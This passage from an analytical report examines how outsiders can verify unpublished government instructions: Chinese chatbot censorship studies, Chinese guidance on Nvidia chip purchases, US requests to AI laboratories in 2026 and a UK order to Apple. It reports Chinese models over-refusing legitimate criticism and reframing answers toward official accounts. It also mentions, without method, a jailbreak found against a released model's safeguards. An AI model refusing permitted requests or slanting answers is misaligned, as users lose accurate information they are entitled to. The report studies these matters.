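The change over time may be larger. In *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested nine models that can interpret images, seven of them Chinese, in 21,708 trials on politically sensitive subjects. They counted refusals separately from answers that promoted the Chinese government's account, such as one that described tanks on Chang'an Avenue in Beijing as a military parade. Across four generations of Alibaba's Qwen models, answers promoting the government's account rose from 4.8% to 7.2%, 21.4% and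 then 33.0%, while refusals went from 9.0% to 5.4%, 2.0% and then 4.6%. An observer who counted only refusals would have thought that Alibaba was relaxing its controls.

The rise is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Yang and colleagues used another AI model to classify the answers, and in a check against three human experts, it missed more than half of the answers they considered slanted. The experts often disagreed with each other about these answers. The four Qwen models also differ in size, and the newest has a different architecture, so it is hard to say how much of the change Alibaba intended.

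### From a refusal to an instruction

These studies show that Chinese chatbots treat Chinese politics differently. They are much weaker evidence that an official told a company to make its chatbot refuse a particular question, because several other causes would produce the same behaviour.

Published rules are the most obvious alternative explanation for a chatbot's refusals. If a company complying with the Interim Measures would refuse 86% of a set of requests with or without a private phone call from the regulator, an observer cannot infer from a refusal whether the call took place. Pan and Xu found some signs that the rules matter. The gap between Chinese and foreign models was much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics, which makes purely technical or commercial explanations less likely. ChatGLM, which refused least among the Chinese models, was also the only one released before the Measures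 took effect. But this is only one model, its academic origins might also explain its openness, and Pan and Xu say that their study does not establish cause.

Models developed under the same rules can censor very differently. DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 and R1 the following month. *R1dacted* (2025) tested V3 on 10,030 prompts that R1 censored. V3 gave a templated pro-China answer to 12.92% of them and refused 0.48%. The comparison exaggerates the difference because the researchers selected prompts that R1 had failed to answer. Even so, someone monitoring DeepSeek that winter might have inferred that Beijing had issued a new order, when a change in training could have had the same effect.

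Companies may also censor more than anyone has asked them to. Liu and colleagues found that the Chinese models refused 42% of requests that criticised the government but involved no organising, which one would not expect from older research on censorship. When asked to classify such requests, three of the four models correctly labelled the criticism as non-mobilising about 95% of the time. A developer that can be penalised for a single forbidden answer, but loses little by refusing unnecessarily, has reason to be overcautious. This is the reverse of what Miller describes on social media, perhaps because a platform that deletes too much loses the posts that attract its users.

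Training data offers a further explanation. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, show that government control of the media affects models through the text they learn from. Commercial models gave more positive answers about China's leaders and institutions when asked in Chinese than in English. Those tests date from 2023 and 2024, but Messing, a co-author, later found that newer models could complete phrases from state media at substantially higher rates. A developer could therefore reproduce official views without being instructed to or intending to. Censorship can also leave gaps in what a model knows. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, a 2025 study of questions about political figures, notes that some apparent refusals occurred only because the model did not recognise the person.

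Training data is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Pan and Xu found that models refused more often in Chinese than in English, as one would expect if Chinese text were responsible, but this difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and foreign models. Liu and colleagues' study provides another rough check. The American models in it also refused more requests about China, by 22.9 percentage points, and Chinese officials are unlikely to have asked for this. The gap for the Chinese models was 62.1 points, which leaves about 39 points specific to Chinese developers. Regulation, overcaution, private instructions and differences in training could all contribute to that remainder, and the study cannot separate them.

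A sudden, narrow change in which questions chatbots refuse to answer would be better evidence of an instruction than a high refusal rate. If several companies' chatbots stopped answering questions about the same minor official in the same week, while their answers on similar topics and the published rules stayed the same, training data would be a poor explanation. To detect such a change, researchers would need to have been asking the same questions regularly before it happened.

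When a model's weights are downloadable, researchers can compare a saved copy, which can't change, with the online service, which the company can alter at any time. DeepSeek's online service sometimes returned the error message "Content Exists Risk" instead of an answer when tested with 646 sensitive prompts, according to *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025). If the service began to block a question that the saved copy still answered, the company must have changed something outside that copy. Only a leaked directive or another independent source could show whether an official had requested the change.

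## China: guidance on buying AI chips

Instructions about chips are easier to check than instructions about chatbots, because the seller is often a foreign company that publishes its sales figures. Between summer 2025 and autumn 2026, journalists reported five sets of unpublished Chinese instructions on which chips and chipmaking machines companies should buy. Most rely on two or three unnamed sources, and Chinese ministries did not confirm the reports.

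### From the H20 notices to the 50% rule

The H20 is a weakened AI chip that the American company Nvidia sold in China to comply with US export rules. The US government began requiring a licence for it in April 2025 and granted licences in August. By then, Chinese authorities had spent several weeks sending notices to a range of companies to discourage its use, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025), which cites unnamed people without saying how many. The guidance was strongest against using H20s for government or national security work, but didn't make clear whether a private company could still buy them for an ordinary chatbot. China's government also applied pressure publicly by questioning whether the chip had built-in vulnerabilities, which Nvidia denied.

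That November, two unnamed sources told Reuters about a firmer instruction, according to The Jakarta Post's *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centers, sources say* (2025). They said regulators had ordered new data centre projects with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove installed foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, and officials would decide on more advanced projects case by case. The 30% threshold could refer to construction, spending or equipment. The sources did not identify the regulators and said it was unclear whether the order applied nationwide. The internet regulator and the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's main planning agency, did not respond to Reuters.

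Daily Sabah's *China reportedly mandates 50% domestic equipment rule for chipmakers* (2025) reports that chipmakers in China need state approval to build or expand a plant. Three people told Reuters in December 2025 that, in recent months, officials had told applicants to prove through procurement tenders that at least half of their chipmaking equipment would be Chinese. Officials usually rejected applications below the threshold, but made exceptions when supplies were short and relaxed the rule for advanced production lines. One source said that officials preferred a share much higher than 50%. Applicants therefore knew the threshold, but couldn't be sure that they had to meet it or that meeting it would be enough. The industry ministry did not respond to a request for comment.

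### The H200 in January 2026

In December 2025, President Trump said he would allow sales to China of the H200, which is roughly six times as powerful as the H20. Reports of Beijing's response changed within a week.

On 7 January, The Information cited two people who said the government had asked some technology companies to pause plans to buy the chip. *Nvidia's chips are back in China?* (Carroll, 2026) notes that the report did not name the companies or say how broad the request was. China's government did not comment on it publicly. A spokesperson for its embassy in Washington told Reuters only that China was committed to "basing its national development on its own strengths" and willing to maintain dialogue.

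The next day, Bloomberg reported that China expected to approve imports as soon as that quarter. Companies could use the chips commercially, but the armed forces, government agencies, state-owned enterprises and critical infrastructure could not, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly tightens Nvidia H200 restrictions, limits purchases to special cases* (2026).

On 13 January, officials summoned technology companies to meetings and told them not to buy H200s unless necessary. That week, customs authorities told customs agents that the chips were not permitted to enter China. *China's customs agents told Nvidia's H200 chips are not permitted, sources say*, another Reuters report, published in The Standard, cites three people for each instruction, and two of them described both. One said the wording was so severe that it was "basically a ban for now". Officials gave no reasons and did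 not say whether the measure was temporary. The customs administration, the industry ministry and the NDRC had not replied when Reuters published.

Taken literally, the two instructions conflict, because a company that needed the chips could not have got them through customs. Officials did not define "necessary", although The Information mentioned university research laboratories as an example. According to The Decoder, the vagueness was probably deliberate, because it left room to loosen the restrictions later. The vagueness would also suit a government that had not yet decided on a policy.

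### Deliveries, and then a halt

Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in January that he expected Beijing's approval of H200 imports to show up as "purchase orders" rather than an announcement. In February, Washington granted the first licences for small amounts of the chips. That month Nvidia reported in *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations* that it had earned nothing from these licences and did not know whether China would allow any imports.

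In May, Washington cleared sales to roughly ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance (Froman, *Beyond Taiwan, a 'Decent Peace' at the Trump-Xi Summit*, 2026). Beijing still had not formally approved imports, according to MLex's *Nvidia excludes China data center revenue from outlook amid H200 delay* (2026). But by late August, unnamed insiders said ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s in recent weeks. *H200流入中国 英伟达坦言相关营收占比不足1%* (2026) adds that the United States had approved up to 100,000 for each Chinese company.

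In September, attention moved to another Nvidia chip, the RTX PRO 5500, built for high-end professional computers. Liu, in *China Weighs Allowing Purchases of New Nvidia Chips by ByteDance, Alibaba*, cites two people who said the government had signalled it could let some companies buy the chip. The industry ministry had asked firms including ByteDance and Alibaba to report their purchase plans, and had told some companies it intended to approve them. Reuters could not verify the report or reach the Chinese government, according to AsiaOne's *China weighs allowing ByteDance, Alibaba to buy new Nvidia chips* (2026). An Nvidia spokesperson, asked by Reuters about the report, complained of both American export controls and "China's own limits on US imports".

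On 17 November, Nvidia said it had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from its Hopper family, which includes the H200, in the previous quarter. It had since stopped shipping them and left China out of its next forecast (Betz, 2026, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*).

| Period | US position | Reported Chinese position | Nvidia's licensed sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
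| August 2025 to January 2026 | H20 licences granted | Avoid the H20 | About $60 million |
| February to April 2026 | First H200 licences | Buy the H200 only if necessary | None |
| May to July 2026 | About ten companies cleared | Small batches of H200s allowed in | Under $0.9 billion |
| August to October 2026 | Up to 100,000 H200s per company | Small batches allowed in as of late August | $2.4 billion |

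### What the commercial records confirm

The H20 notices have the best independent support. In August 2025, Nvidia thought it might sell up to $5 billion worth of H20s in one quarter if "geopolitical issues" eased, according to Fortune (2025). It sold about $50 million worth, or 1% of that. Weak overall demand for AI chips can't explain the shortfall, because Nvidia's worldwide data centre revenue was growing fast.

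A year later, Nvidia stated in its quarterly filing that H20 sales "were restricted by the PRC government". This is much stronger evidence than an anonymous remark, because a listed company can face lawsuits if it misleads investors. The statement was also slightly awkward for Nvidia, which had lobbied Washington to allow more sales and now had to report that they had not followed when permission came. But Nvidia did not receive the notices itself, and its earlier explanation was mixed. VectorShift's summary of its November 2025 earnings call mentions growing competition in China as well as geopolitics.

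Sales figures are not a direct test of the January instructions on the H200, because Nvidia had no licence to ship the chip until February. Later records support the claim that Beijing held purchases back. Nvidia used the same words about Chinese restrictions on the H200. It also said it had made only a fraction of the shipments its licences allowed, so American limits do not fully explain the low sales. The company took a $0.4 billion charge for excess stock and purchase commitments.

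The gap between orders and deliveries suggests the same thing. Reuters' sources had said that Chinese companies ordered more than two million H200s at around $27,000 each, or $54 billion. Nvidia's licensed sales up to October 2026 came to less than $3.3 billion, about 6% of that. However, the order figure is unconfirmed, and companies that expect rationing may order more than they need. Accounts also differ on how firm the orders were. The Information reported that some Chinese server makers had placed non-refundable orders, while Nvidia said it did not take payment for undelivered chips.

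The August report of small deliveries is roughly consistent with Nvidia's figures. At $27,000 each, 20,000 chips would bring in $540 million, or 0.6% of Nvidia's data centre revenue for the quarter to July. Nvidia put the actual share below 1%, although some of the 20,000 chips may have arrived after the quarter ended.

Bloomberg reported that China expected to approve imports as soon as the first quarter of 2026, but Caixin Global (2026) reported in late May that Nvidia still had no H200 revenue from China. Bloomberg's report may still have been accurate about what officials intended in January.

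Nvidia's forecasts are less useful than its sales as evidence about China's restrictions. The company assumed no data centre computing revenue from China in the outlooks it published in February, May and August 2026. The August outlook, in Nvidia (2026), covered a quarter in which it sold $2.4 billion of chips there. An observer who took that forecast as a sign that the restrictions would continue would have been misled.

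The order on state-funded data centres has not been independently confirmed. One of the two sources mentioned a suspended project in a north-western province, but this is not separate evidence because it comes from the same source. Nvidia's accounts are little help because its H20 sales were already close to zero and the more powerful chips covered by the order were entering China through the grey market. Reuters used government tenders to estimate that AI data centres had drawn more than $100 billion in state funding since 2021. A researcher could check whether requests for foreign chips disappeared from these tenders after October 2025, if the tenders name the chips.

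The evidence for the 50% rule is mixed. State-affiliated buyers placed a record 421 orders for Chinese lithography machines and parts in 2025, according to public procurement data. The orders totaled about 850 million yuan, an average of only 2 million yuan (less than $300,000) each, so many must have been for parts or small tools. Revenue at two Chinese equipment makers, Naura and AMEC, grew by 30% and 44% in the first half of 2025. The Decoder took Naura's growth as a sign that the rule was working, but officials seem to have given the instruction mainly later in the year. A former Naura employee told Reuters that Chinese chipmakers had begun switching to domestic suppliers after the US restrictions of 2023. Sales figures from foreign suppliers such as Tokyo Electron would be a better test, if they covered machines that China could still freely import.

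Customs statistics would add little, because trade categories do not separate an H200 from other processors. Billing addresses can mislead about where chips go. Fortune reported that Nvidia's revenue from customers invoiced in Singapore rose 80% in a year to $10.1 billion, although the company said the products were "almost always shipped elsewhere". The US government probably has the best count of licensed H200s, since each one must pass through the United States for inspection and incurs a 25% tariff there.

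Even an exact count would not explain why shipments stopped in November. The cause could be Chinese guidance or the tighter American rules, as with the weak orders Bessent described. When two governments restrict the same trade, the seller's accounts show when sales fell but not which government was responsible. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) describes the halt as raising doubts about the whole licensing arrangement.

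### Beijing's aims

Because officials gave no reasons in January, outsiders have had to infer them. Caixin Global reported that Trump attributed the block on H200 purchases to China's strategy of self-sufficiency. The 50% rule fits this explanation well. So does a quota that officials were reportedly considering in January, which would have required anyone buying H200s to buy Chinese AI chips too. The exceptions also fit, since officials relaxed the equipment rule for advanced production lines, where Chinese suppliers were weakest, and signalled approval of the RTX PRO 5500 when Chinese AI companies were short of computing power.

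Security concerns would explain why the H20 notices were strictest about government work, and why the plan reported on 8 January excluded the armed forces and critical infrastructure. China had acted openly on such grounds in 2023, when it banned the American company Micron's products from critical infrastructure. But fear of a hidden flaw does not explain the proposed quota, because buying Chinese chips as well would not make a compromised chip any safer.

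Reuters also raised the possibility that Beijing was using the restrictions to bargain with Washington. Informal instructions suit this purpose because officials can withdraw them in a meeting. China's antitrust regulator also put public pressure on Nvidia in September 2025, when it published a preliminary finding that the company had broken the terms of an earlier merger approval by complying with US export controls. However, the timing of chip sales gives the bargaining theory little support. Beijing did not immediately let the chips in after Washington cleared more buyers in May, and Nvidia announced its halt two days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, though either event could still be interpreted as a negotiating move.

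Industrial policy probably explains most of the guidance, with security concerns adding stricter limits for state users. Beijing may also have lacked a single aim. Froman describes a debate within China over whether companies should be allowed to buy Nvidia's chips or be required to buy Huawei's, which could explain some of the contradictory reports in January.

### Why instructions about research are harder to see

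The chip guidance showed up in commercial records because it affected a company outside the Chinese government's control. Nvidia has to report its results to investors every quarter, and unsold chips affect those results. If an official privately tells a Chinese laboratory to skip a safety test or start a line of research, no foreign supplier has to report a loss. At most, an outside testing firm might notice that its contract had ended.

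Even with chips, the evidence took months to appear. The H20 notices went out in the summer of 2025, and Nvidia reported the missing orders that November. A rival state that waited for such figures could respond to a suspected breach of an AI agreement several months late.

The records also covered only part of China's supply. Grey-market chips do not appear in Nvidia's licensed sales, and Chinese-made chips do not appear in any foreign seller's accounts. If the guidance succeeds and companies buy from Huawei instead, outsiders will lose some of the evidence that revealed the guidance. Any count of China's computing power would then depend more on records and sites inside China.

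## United States: requests to AI laboratories in 2026

Outsiders learned how US officials steered American AI laboratories in 2026 mostly from company statements and leaks. Nvidia's accounts had revealed China's chip guidance, but no supplier's accounts revealed what US officials were doing. The main steps concerned two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, then OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and finally the laboratories' unreleased research.

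| Date in 2026 | Step | Type | How the public learned of it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | White House refuses to let Anthropic widen access to Mythos | Request | Commentary that cites no official document | Unknown |
| 2 June | Executive Order 14409 | Formal order | The White House announced it | None |
| By 12 June | Officials ask Anthropic to fix or withdraw Fable 5 | Request | A former official described it after Anthropic had refused | Days |
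| 12 June | Commerce Department restricts Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Formal order, text unpublished | Both models went offline, and Anthropic explained why | Hours |
| By 25 June | Officials ask OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 | Request | Leaked staff memo and an unnamed source | Unknown, but the news came a day before the limit took effect |
| By 1 August | Government completes its review framework | Unpublished rule | An official confirmed that it existed | About two days, with the contents withheld |
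| October and November | Laboratories pause some cryptography research for the National Security Agency | Request | Leaks from 30 November | Roughly one to two months for Anthropic |

The laboratories already knew that a dispute with the US government could harm them. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company tried to limit how the government could use its models. That dispute was still in court in the summer (HSF Kramer, 2026).

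### Mythos and the executive order

Anthropic's Mythos model is unusually good at finding flaws in software. In April, Anthropic judged it too dangerous for public release and gave it to the US government and a few dozen cybersecurity and technology companies, under a scheme called Project Glasswing. When Anthropic wanted to let more companies in, the White House refused. The commentator thezvi, in *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, doubts that the White House had the legal authority to refuse, but reports that Anthropic complied. The European Union had been pressing Anthropic to give its key firms access, and Anthropic had wanted to agree. It is unclear whether the White House was worried about security or annoyed with the Europeans.

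Around the same time, Google, Microsoft and xAI joined Anthropic and OpenAI in agreeing to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, screen their models before release. According to thezvi, these tests had so far carried no consequences. Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in government contracts, argued that officials might not need a licensing law, since they could make cooperation a condition of selling to the government.

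On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave agencies 60 days to set up a framework for reviewing powerful models. Developers could give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before release. The order is a formal instruction to agencies, but it only invites companies to take part and states that the arrangement is not a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

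### The letter of 12 June

Within days, Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of its most powerful model with added safeguards for public use. A tester, reportedly Amazon, then found a jailbreak, a way around those safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, considered the flaw grave and said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. Anthropic said the jailbreak exposed only a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find.

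At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those it employed. HSF Kramer says the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not reliably sort users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The department did not publish its legal basis. Rozenshtein thinks it most likely used an "is informed" letter, which lets export-control officials impose a licence requirement on a single company immediately and without public consultation. The department had used such letters to block chip sales to China, but nobody had applied export controls to an AI model before. The legal argument is weak because it is far from clear that using a model remotely counts as an export. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to bring foreign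 remote access under export controls, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

The letter was therefore a formal order whose text and legal basis stayed private, but it was not strictly a secret formal order, because Anthropic publicly quoted its main instruction. Anthropic could hardly have hidden the order's effects anyway. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* reports that more than a hundred cyber and technology executives asked the administration to lift the ban. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) cites two unnamed people who said that even parts of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US eavesdropping and code-breaking agency, lost access to Mythos 5.

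The department restored access to Mythos 5 for a limited group of trusted users on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), five Democratic senators later complained that the two sides had negotiated this outcome out of public view. Outsiders knew the exact dates the ban began and ended, but not everything Anthropic had promised in return.

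The request that came before the letter reveals more about verification. The public learned of it because Anthropic refused, the government escalated, and Sacks then wanted to justify the escalation. If Anthropic had agreed, its customers might have noticed only a software update.

### GPT-5.6

OpenAI agreed to a government request to limit the initial release of GPT-5.6. On 25 June, Axios reported in *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, citing one unnamed source, that the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy had asked the company to offer the model first to a small set of government-approved partners. Earlier that day, The Information had reported on a memo in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff about the limited launch and wrote that this was "not our preferred long term model" for releases.

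OpenAI limited access to GPT-5.6 on 26 June and released it widely on 9 July. The date of the original request is unknown, because the company was already discussing the release with officials before the Commerce Department sent its letter to Anthropic. In Semafor's view, the request cemented the administration's shift from a hands-off policy to intervention. A source told Axios that officials were responding to the model's "Mythos-like" capability and had not suddenly become stricter.

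The government gave shifting accounts of its role. Axios reported in June that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model. According to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*, the White House said in July that it had neither approved nor disapproved OpenAI's decision. Both could be true in a narrow sense, since the decision legally belonged to OpenAI. By then Altman was calling the process "very productive" on television. He may have changed his mind, but he also expected to go through the process again, which may have given him a reason to praise it.

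### A framework that outsiders cannot read

On Monday 3 August, a White House official said that the government had completed the review framework by its deadline. The Next Web reports that the administration had classified the benchmarks of a model's hacking ability and the threshold that determines which models the framework covers. Developers would learn the threshold "as appropriate". The framework itself was unclassified, but the official said this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

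The next day, officials met Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies. In *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, Forlini (2026) described the document under discussion as a draft and could not tell whether it was final.

This rule was unusual because officials wrote it under a published order, as they would a secret formal order, but companies could decline to take part. Outsiders knew who had written it and how long a review could last, but not which models it covered. If a laboratory released a model without a review, outsiders could not tell whether the laboratory had declined to take part or the model fell below the threshold.

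Some of what officials told companies that month sounded less voluntary. On 16 August, the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) carried a New York Times report that the administration had called in executives and said the government would review new models. Reviewers would check that nobody could use the models to make biological weapons, or to break into classified systems or the networks that control nuclear weapons. In December, VandeHei (2026) wrote in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models". He compared the administration's practice to "a secret regulatory regime" but named none of the models, so it is hard to say how many cases there are beyond those already known.

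### Who paused cryptography research?

Over the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that their models were making faster progress than expected on mathematics relevant to encryption, according to VandeHei. The administration asked them to pause this work.

The first public sign came on 30 November, when The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math* reported that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, had recently told staff to stop using the company's AI on problems whose solutions might break cryptography. Four more accounts followed within a week.

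| Account | Which companies | When | What stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| The New York Times, 3 December | The NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic | Request made "in recent weeks" | All cryptography research except by a small team coordinating with the NSA |
| Companies' joint statement, 5 December | No mention of a request or a pause | Exact discovery dates withheld | Nothing, though the companies restricted access to their findings |
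| Axios, 6 December | The administration asked "the labs", and it is "unclear if all did" pause | Private talks since summer | Work on mathematics that could help to break encryption |
| Reuters, 6 December | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all paused | Anthropic since October, Google in November | AI-powered cryptography research, now at "a virtual standstill" |

*NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) relays the New York Times account, and *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Geo News, 2026) carries the Reuters account. Both accounts relied on unnamed people. Most of their differences are easy to reconcile. Reuters may have learned about Google later, and a company could halt its ordinary research while a small team carried on. But Reuters' sources said all three companies had paused, while Axios was not sure. The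 Reuters account is more specific, although only one of its two sources gave the October date for Anthropic.

The joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) does not mention a pause. The two companies wrote that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, reported them promptly to the government and restricted access to the findings. They described testing their models' cryptographic abilities in the present tense, and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. These passages suggest that research was continuing, but the companies also said that they had consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when, so their silence about a pause is poor evidence either way.

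The nearest thing to confirmation came from Altman, who said on a podcast broadcast on 6 December that the government had "correctly" reserved for itself the decision about how such work is done and "who sees what when". His statement confirms that officials were involved, but not that his company had stopped.

OpenAI very probably halted some of its work, since The Information's report of Chen's instruction supports the later accounts. Anthropic probably did too. The claim about Google is less certain because it comes only from Reuters' sources. It is still unknown whether any of the three stopped completely, when each stopped, what the small teams continued to do, and whether the NSA approached other companies. The NSA, Anthropic and Google did not respond to Reuters.

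If Anthropic paused in October, the press did not report the NSA's role until five to nine weeks later. One of Reuters' sources said the company lost nearly two months to the pause, which suggests the longer end of that range.

The NSA was also considering lasting restrictions. Sources told Reuters that it had shared proposed rules with AI companies that would require US security clearances for people doing sensitive cryptography work and let the agency see significant findings first. Governments often require clearances for secret contract work but have rarely used them to restrict theoretical science. Reuters could not determine whether the proposals would become formal requirements or which agency would enforce them.

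### Getting informal pressure before a court

American courts have been ruling on jawboning since the 1960s, mostly in cases about speech. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission had sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young people, with a reminder that it could recommend prosecution. The Supreme Court held that this was a system of informal censorship that violated the First Amendment.

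Lower courts then disagreed about how much pressure officials could apply. *Enforcing the First Amendment in an Era of Jawboning*, by the law professor Lakier, describes how some courts looked at what officials intended, while others required a threat strong enough to "overwhelm the private party". In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association alleged that a New York financial regulator had pressed insurers to cut ties with it because of its gun-rights advocacy. The Supreme Court held unanimously that officials may not use the threat of regulatory sanctions in this way.

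Lakier argues that *Vullo* categorically bars officials from intentionally using threats or promises to suppress speech that the Constitution would not let them ban directly. On her reading, it does not matter how small the threat is or whether it works. She admits that lower courts may read the decision more narrowly, because the justices kept close to the facts of the case and did not expressly reject the earlier rulings.

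*Murthy v. Missouri*, decided a month after *Vullo*, shows how hard it is to get a court to decide that question. Two states and five social media users claimed that federal officials had pressed platforms to remove posts, many about COVID-19. The Supreme Court dismissed the case without deciding whether anyone had been coerced. The users had not shown that officials were likely to cause their posts to be removed in future, and the platforms had been removing similar material for their own reasons before the officials got involved. The United States lost its case about Japanese film for much the same reason, since the market had looked similar before the guidance.

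A legal challenge to the cryptography request would face all these difficulties. The person suing would have to know about the request and show that it had harmed them, for example by stopping them from publishing a paper. They would also have to show that the company would not have stopped the work anyway. The pressure would have to amount to a threat or a promise. According to Lakier, officials can appeal to news organisations' civic responsibilities when asking them to withhold information that might harm national security, and much informal action of this kind has always been considered constitutional. The NSA's request may have been only an appeal of this kind. A judge might also decide that running experiments on a company's computers is not speech.

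The company has the best evidence but is usually the least willing to sue. HSF Kramer describes the review framework as voluntary but backed by the threat of immediate export controls. After the letter sent to Anthropic in June, no laboratory needed an official to state that threat. It would still be difficult to prove in court that a polite request in October had relied on that letter.

A formal order is much easier to challenge. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued over the June restrictions and could cite a government directive and the date its Canadian teams lost access. Anthropic chose to negotiate, and HSF Kramer suggests negotiation may bring faster and better results than litigation. If other companies do the same, courts will rarely hear about such pressure from the companies that received it.

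### Security, speed and the critics

The cryptography case provides the strongest argument for secrecy, because news of the pause could itself have helped attackers. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials also feared China could steal the work, since the laboratories are responsible for their own security. He considers the government's handling of the encryption problem "smart, proactive thinking", but he cannot explain why the government hides its wider scrutiny of models.

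Officials also had reason to fear a panic. In the first days of December, a series of warnings about encryption from officials and companies left even cybersecurity experts unsure how serious the threat was, and cryptocurrency prices plunged. On 5 December a US official said that "people don't need to hoard food", according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026). The episode also supports the critics, because speculation had been spreading for days before the government and the laboratories coordinated their statements.

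The senators' letter of 3 August accepts that the administration may have had real security concerns. Its main argument is that customers will turn to Chinese models if they cannot predict when Washington will switch a model off. As evidence, the senators say that one Chinese laboratory's share price roughly doubled after the June ban. One share price is weak support for such a broad claim, but the worry is plausible because so many customers lost access in a single evening.

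They put nine questions to the administration and asked for answers within 30 days. In one, they asked what legal authority officials rely on when telling a company, "formally or informally", to modify a model, and how officials record those demands under federal public records laws. A written record of each request, even a classified one, would at least give a later investigator evidence to examine.

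Neil Chilson, whom thezvi cites, argues that informal decisions favour well-connected companies and can be worse than formal regulation. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations wrote that "we can't have secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that restricting American cryptographers would fail because foreign companies would do the same research. If he is right, secrecy allows some time to replace weak encryption but cannot prevent the discoveries.

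A source told Axios that the government might not have needed export controls in June if it and the industry had already agreed on a standard for rating how serious a jailbreak is.

Much of this criticism is compatible with keeping dangerous details secret. The senators offered to accept a classified annex, but wanted the process, the legal authorities and the names of the agencies in charge to be public. Security is a good reason to hide a cryptographic weakness and perhaps a test threshold, but a much weaker reason to hide who may stop a research project and under what law. The government can also act quickly without resorting to an informal request. The Commerce Department's letter was a formal order, and it took effect the same evening.

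### What Beijing could confirm

A rival government would want to know about a pause in research that might break widely used encryption. If a Chinese official had tried in early December to establish whether American laboratories had stopped, the official would have found anonymous reports that disagreed on who had paused, a company statement that did not mention a pause, and no comment from the NSA.

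The NSA breaks codes. The New York Times reported that a small team at each company could continue in coordination with the agency, and Reuters' sources said that the agency wanted to see significant findings first. To Beijing, this could also suggest that the research had moved closer to American intelligence. Soviet officials made a similar mistake about the end of the American biological weapons programme.

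Chinese observers have looked for hidden motives even in public American calls for restraint. On 4 June, Anthropic urged the world's major laboratories to slow or temporarily pause their most advanced research. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) noted that the company had reportedly filed for a share sale days earlier.

Beijing could test little for itself. It could check whether the companies' public models refuse to help with attacks on cryptography, since OpenAI and Anthropic said they were strengthening those safeguards, but a refusal would not reveal any research on unreleased models. A drop in published papers would not be informative either, because the companies had already said they would withhold their methods. Beijing is unlikely to get direct access. When a representative of a Chinese think tank pressed Anthropic for access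 to Mythos at a meeting in Singapore, the company refused and the White House was alarmed, according to TelecomLive's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks*.

The pause might have been persuasive if Beijing could have seen how much of their lead American laboratories would give up. One of Reuters' sources said some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If Chinese laboratories kept working, a pause of nearly two months would use up almost two-thirds of that lead in the affected research. Washington could hardly prove this loss without showing which experiments had stopped. American officials could mention the pause in the new US-China dialogue, but Beijing would have only their word for it. Independent evaluators already working inside some laboratories might be able to confirm the pause without describing the research, unless the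 NSA's proposed clearance rules kept them out.

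## United Kingdom: the secret order to Apple

In January 2025, according to press reports, the British government secretly ordered Apple to keep encrypted customer data accessible to the police and intelligence agencies. Unlike the American requests to AI laboratories, this was a formal order made under a published statute. No official body confirmed that the order existed until 21 months after the first leak.

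### The notice and the duty of silence

The order was a technical capability notice, which requires a company to maintain the ability to help with investigations. Officials still need a warrant to obtain a particular person's data. Under the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, the Home Secretary must consult the company first, consider the likely cost and the number of users affected, and put the notice in writing. A notice lapses after two years unless the Home Secretary renews it or adds requirements. The Home Office's *Notices regime code of practice* explains that a Judicial Commissioner, a senior judge who oversees surveillance powers, must also approve the decision to issue a notice.

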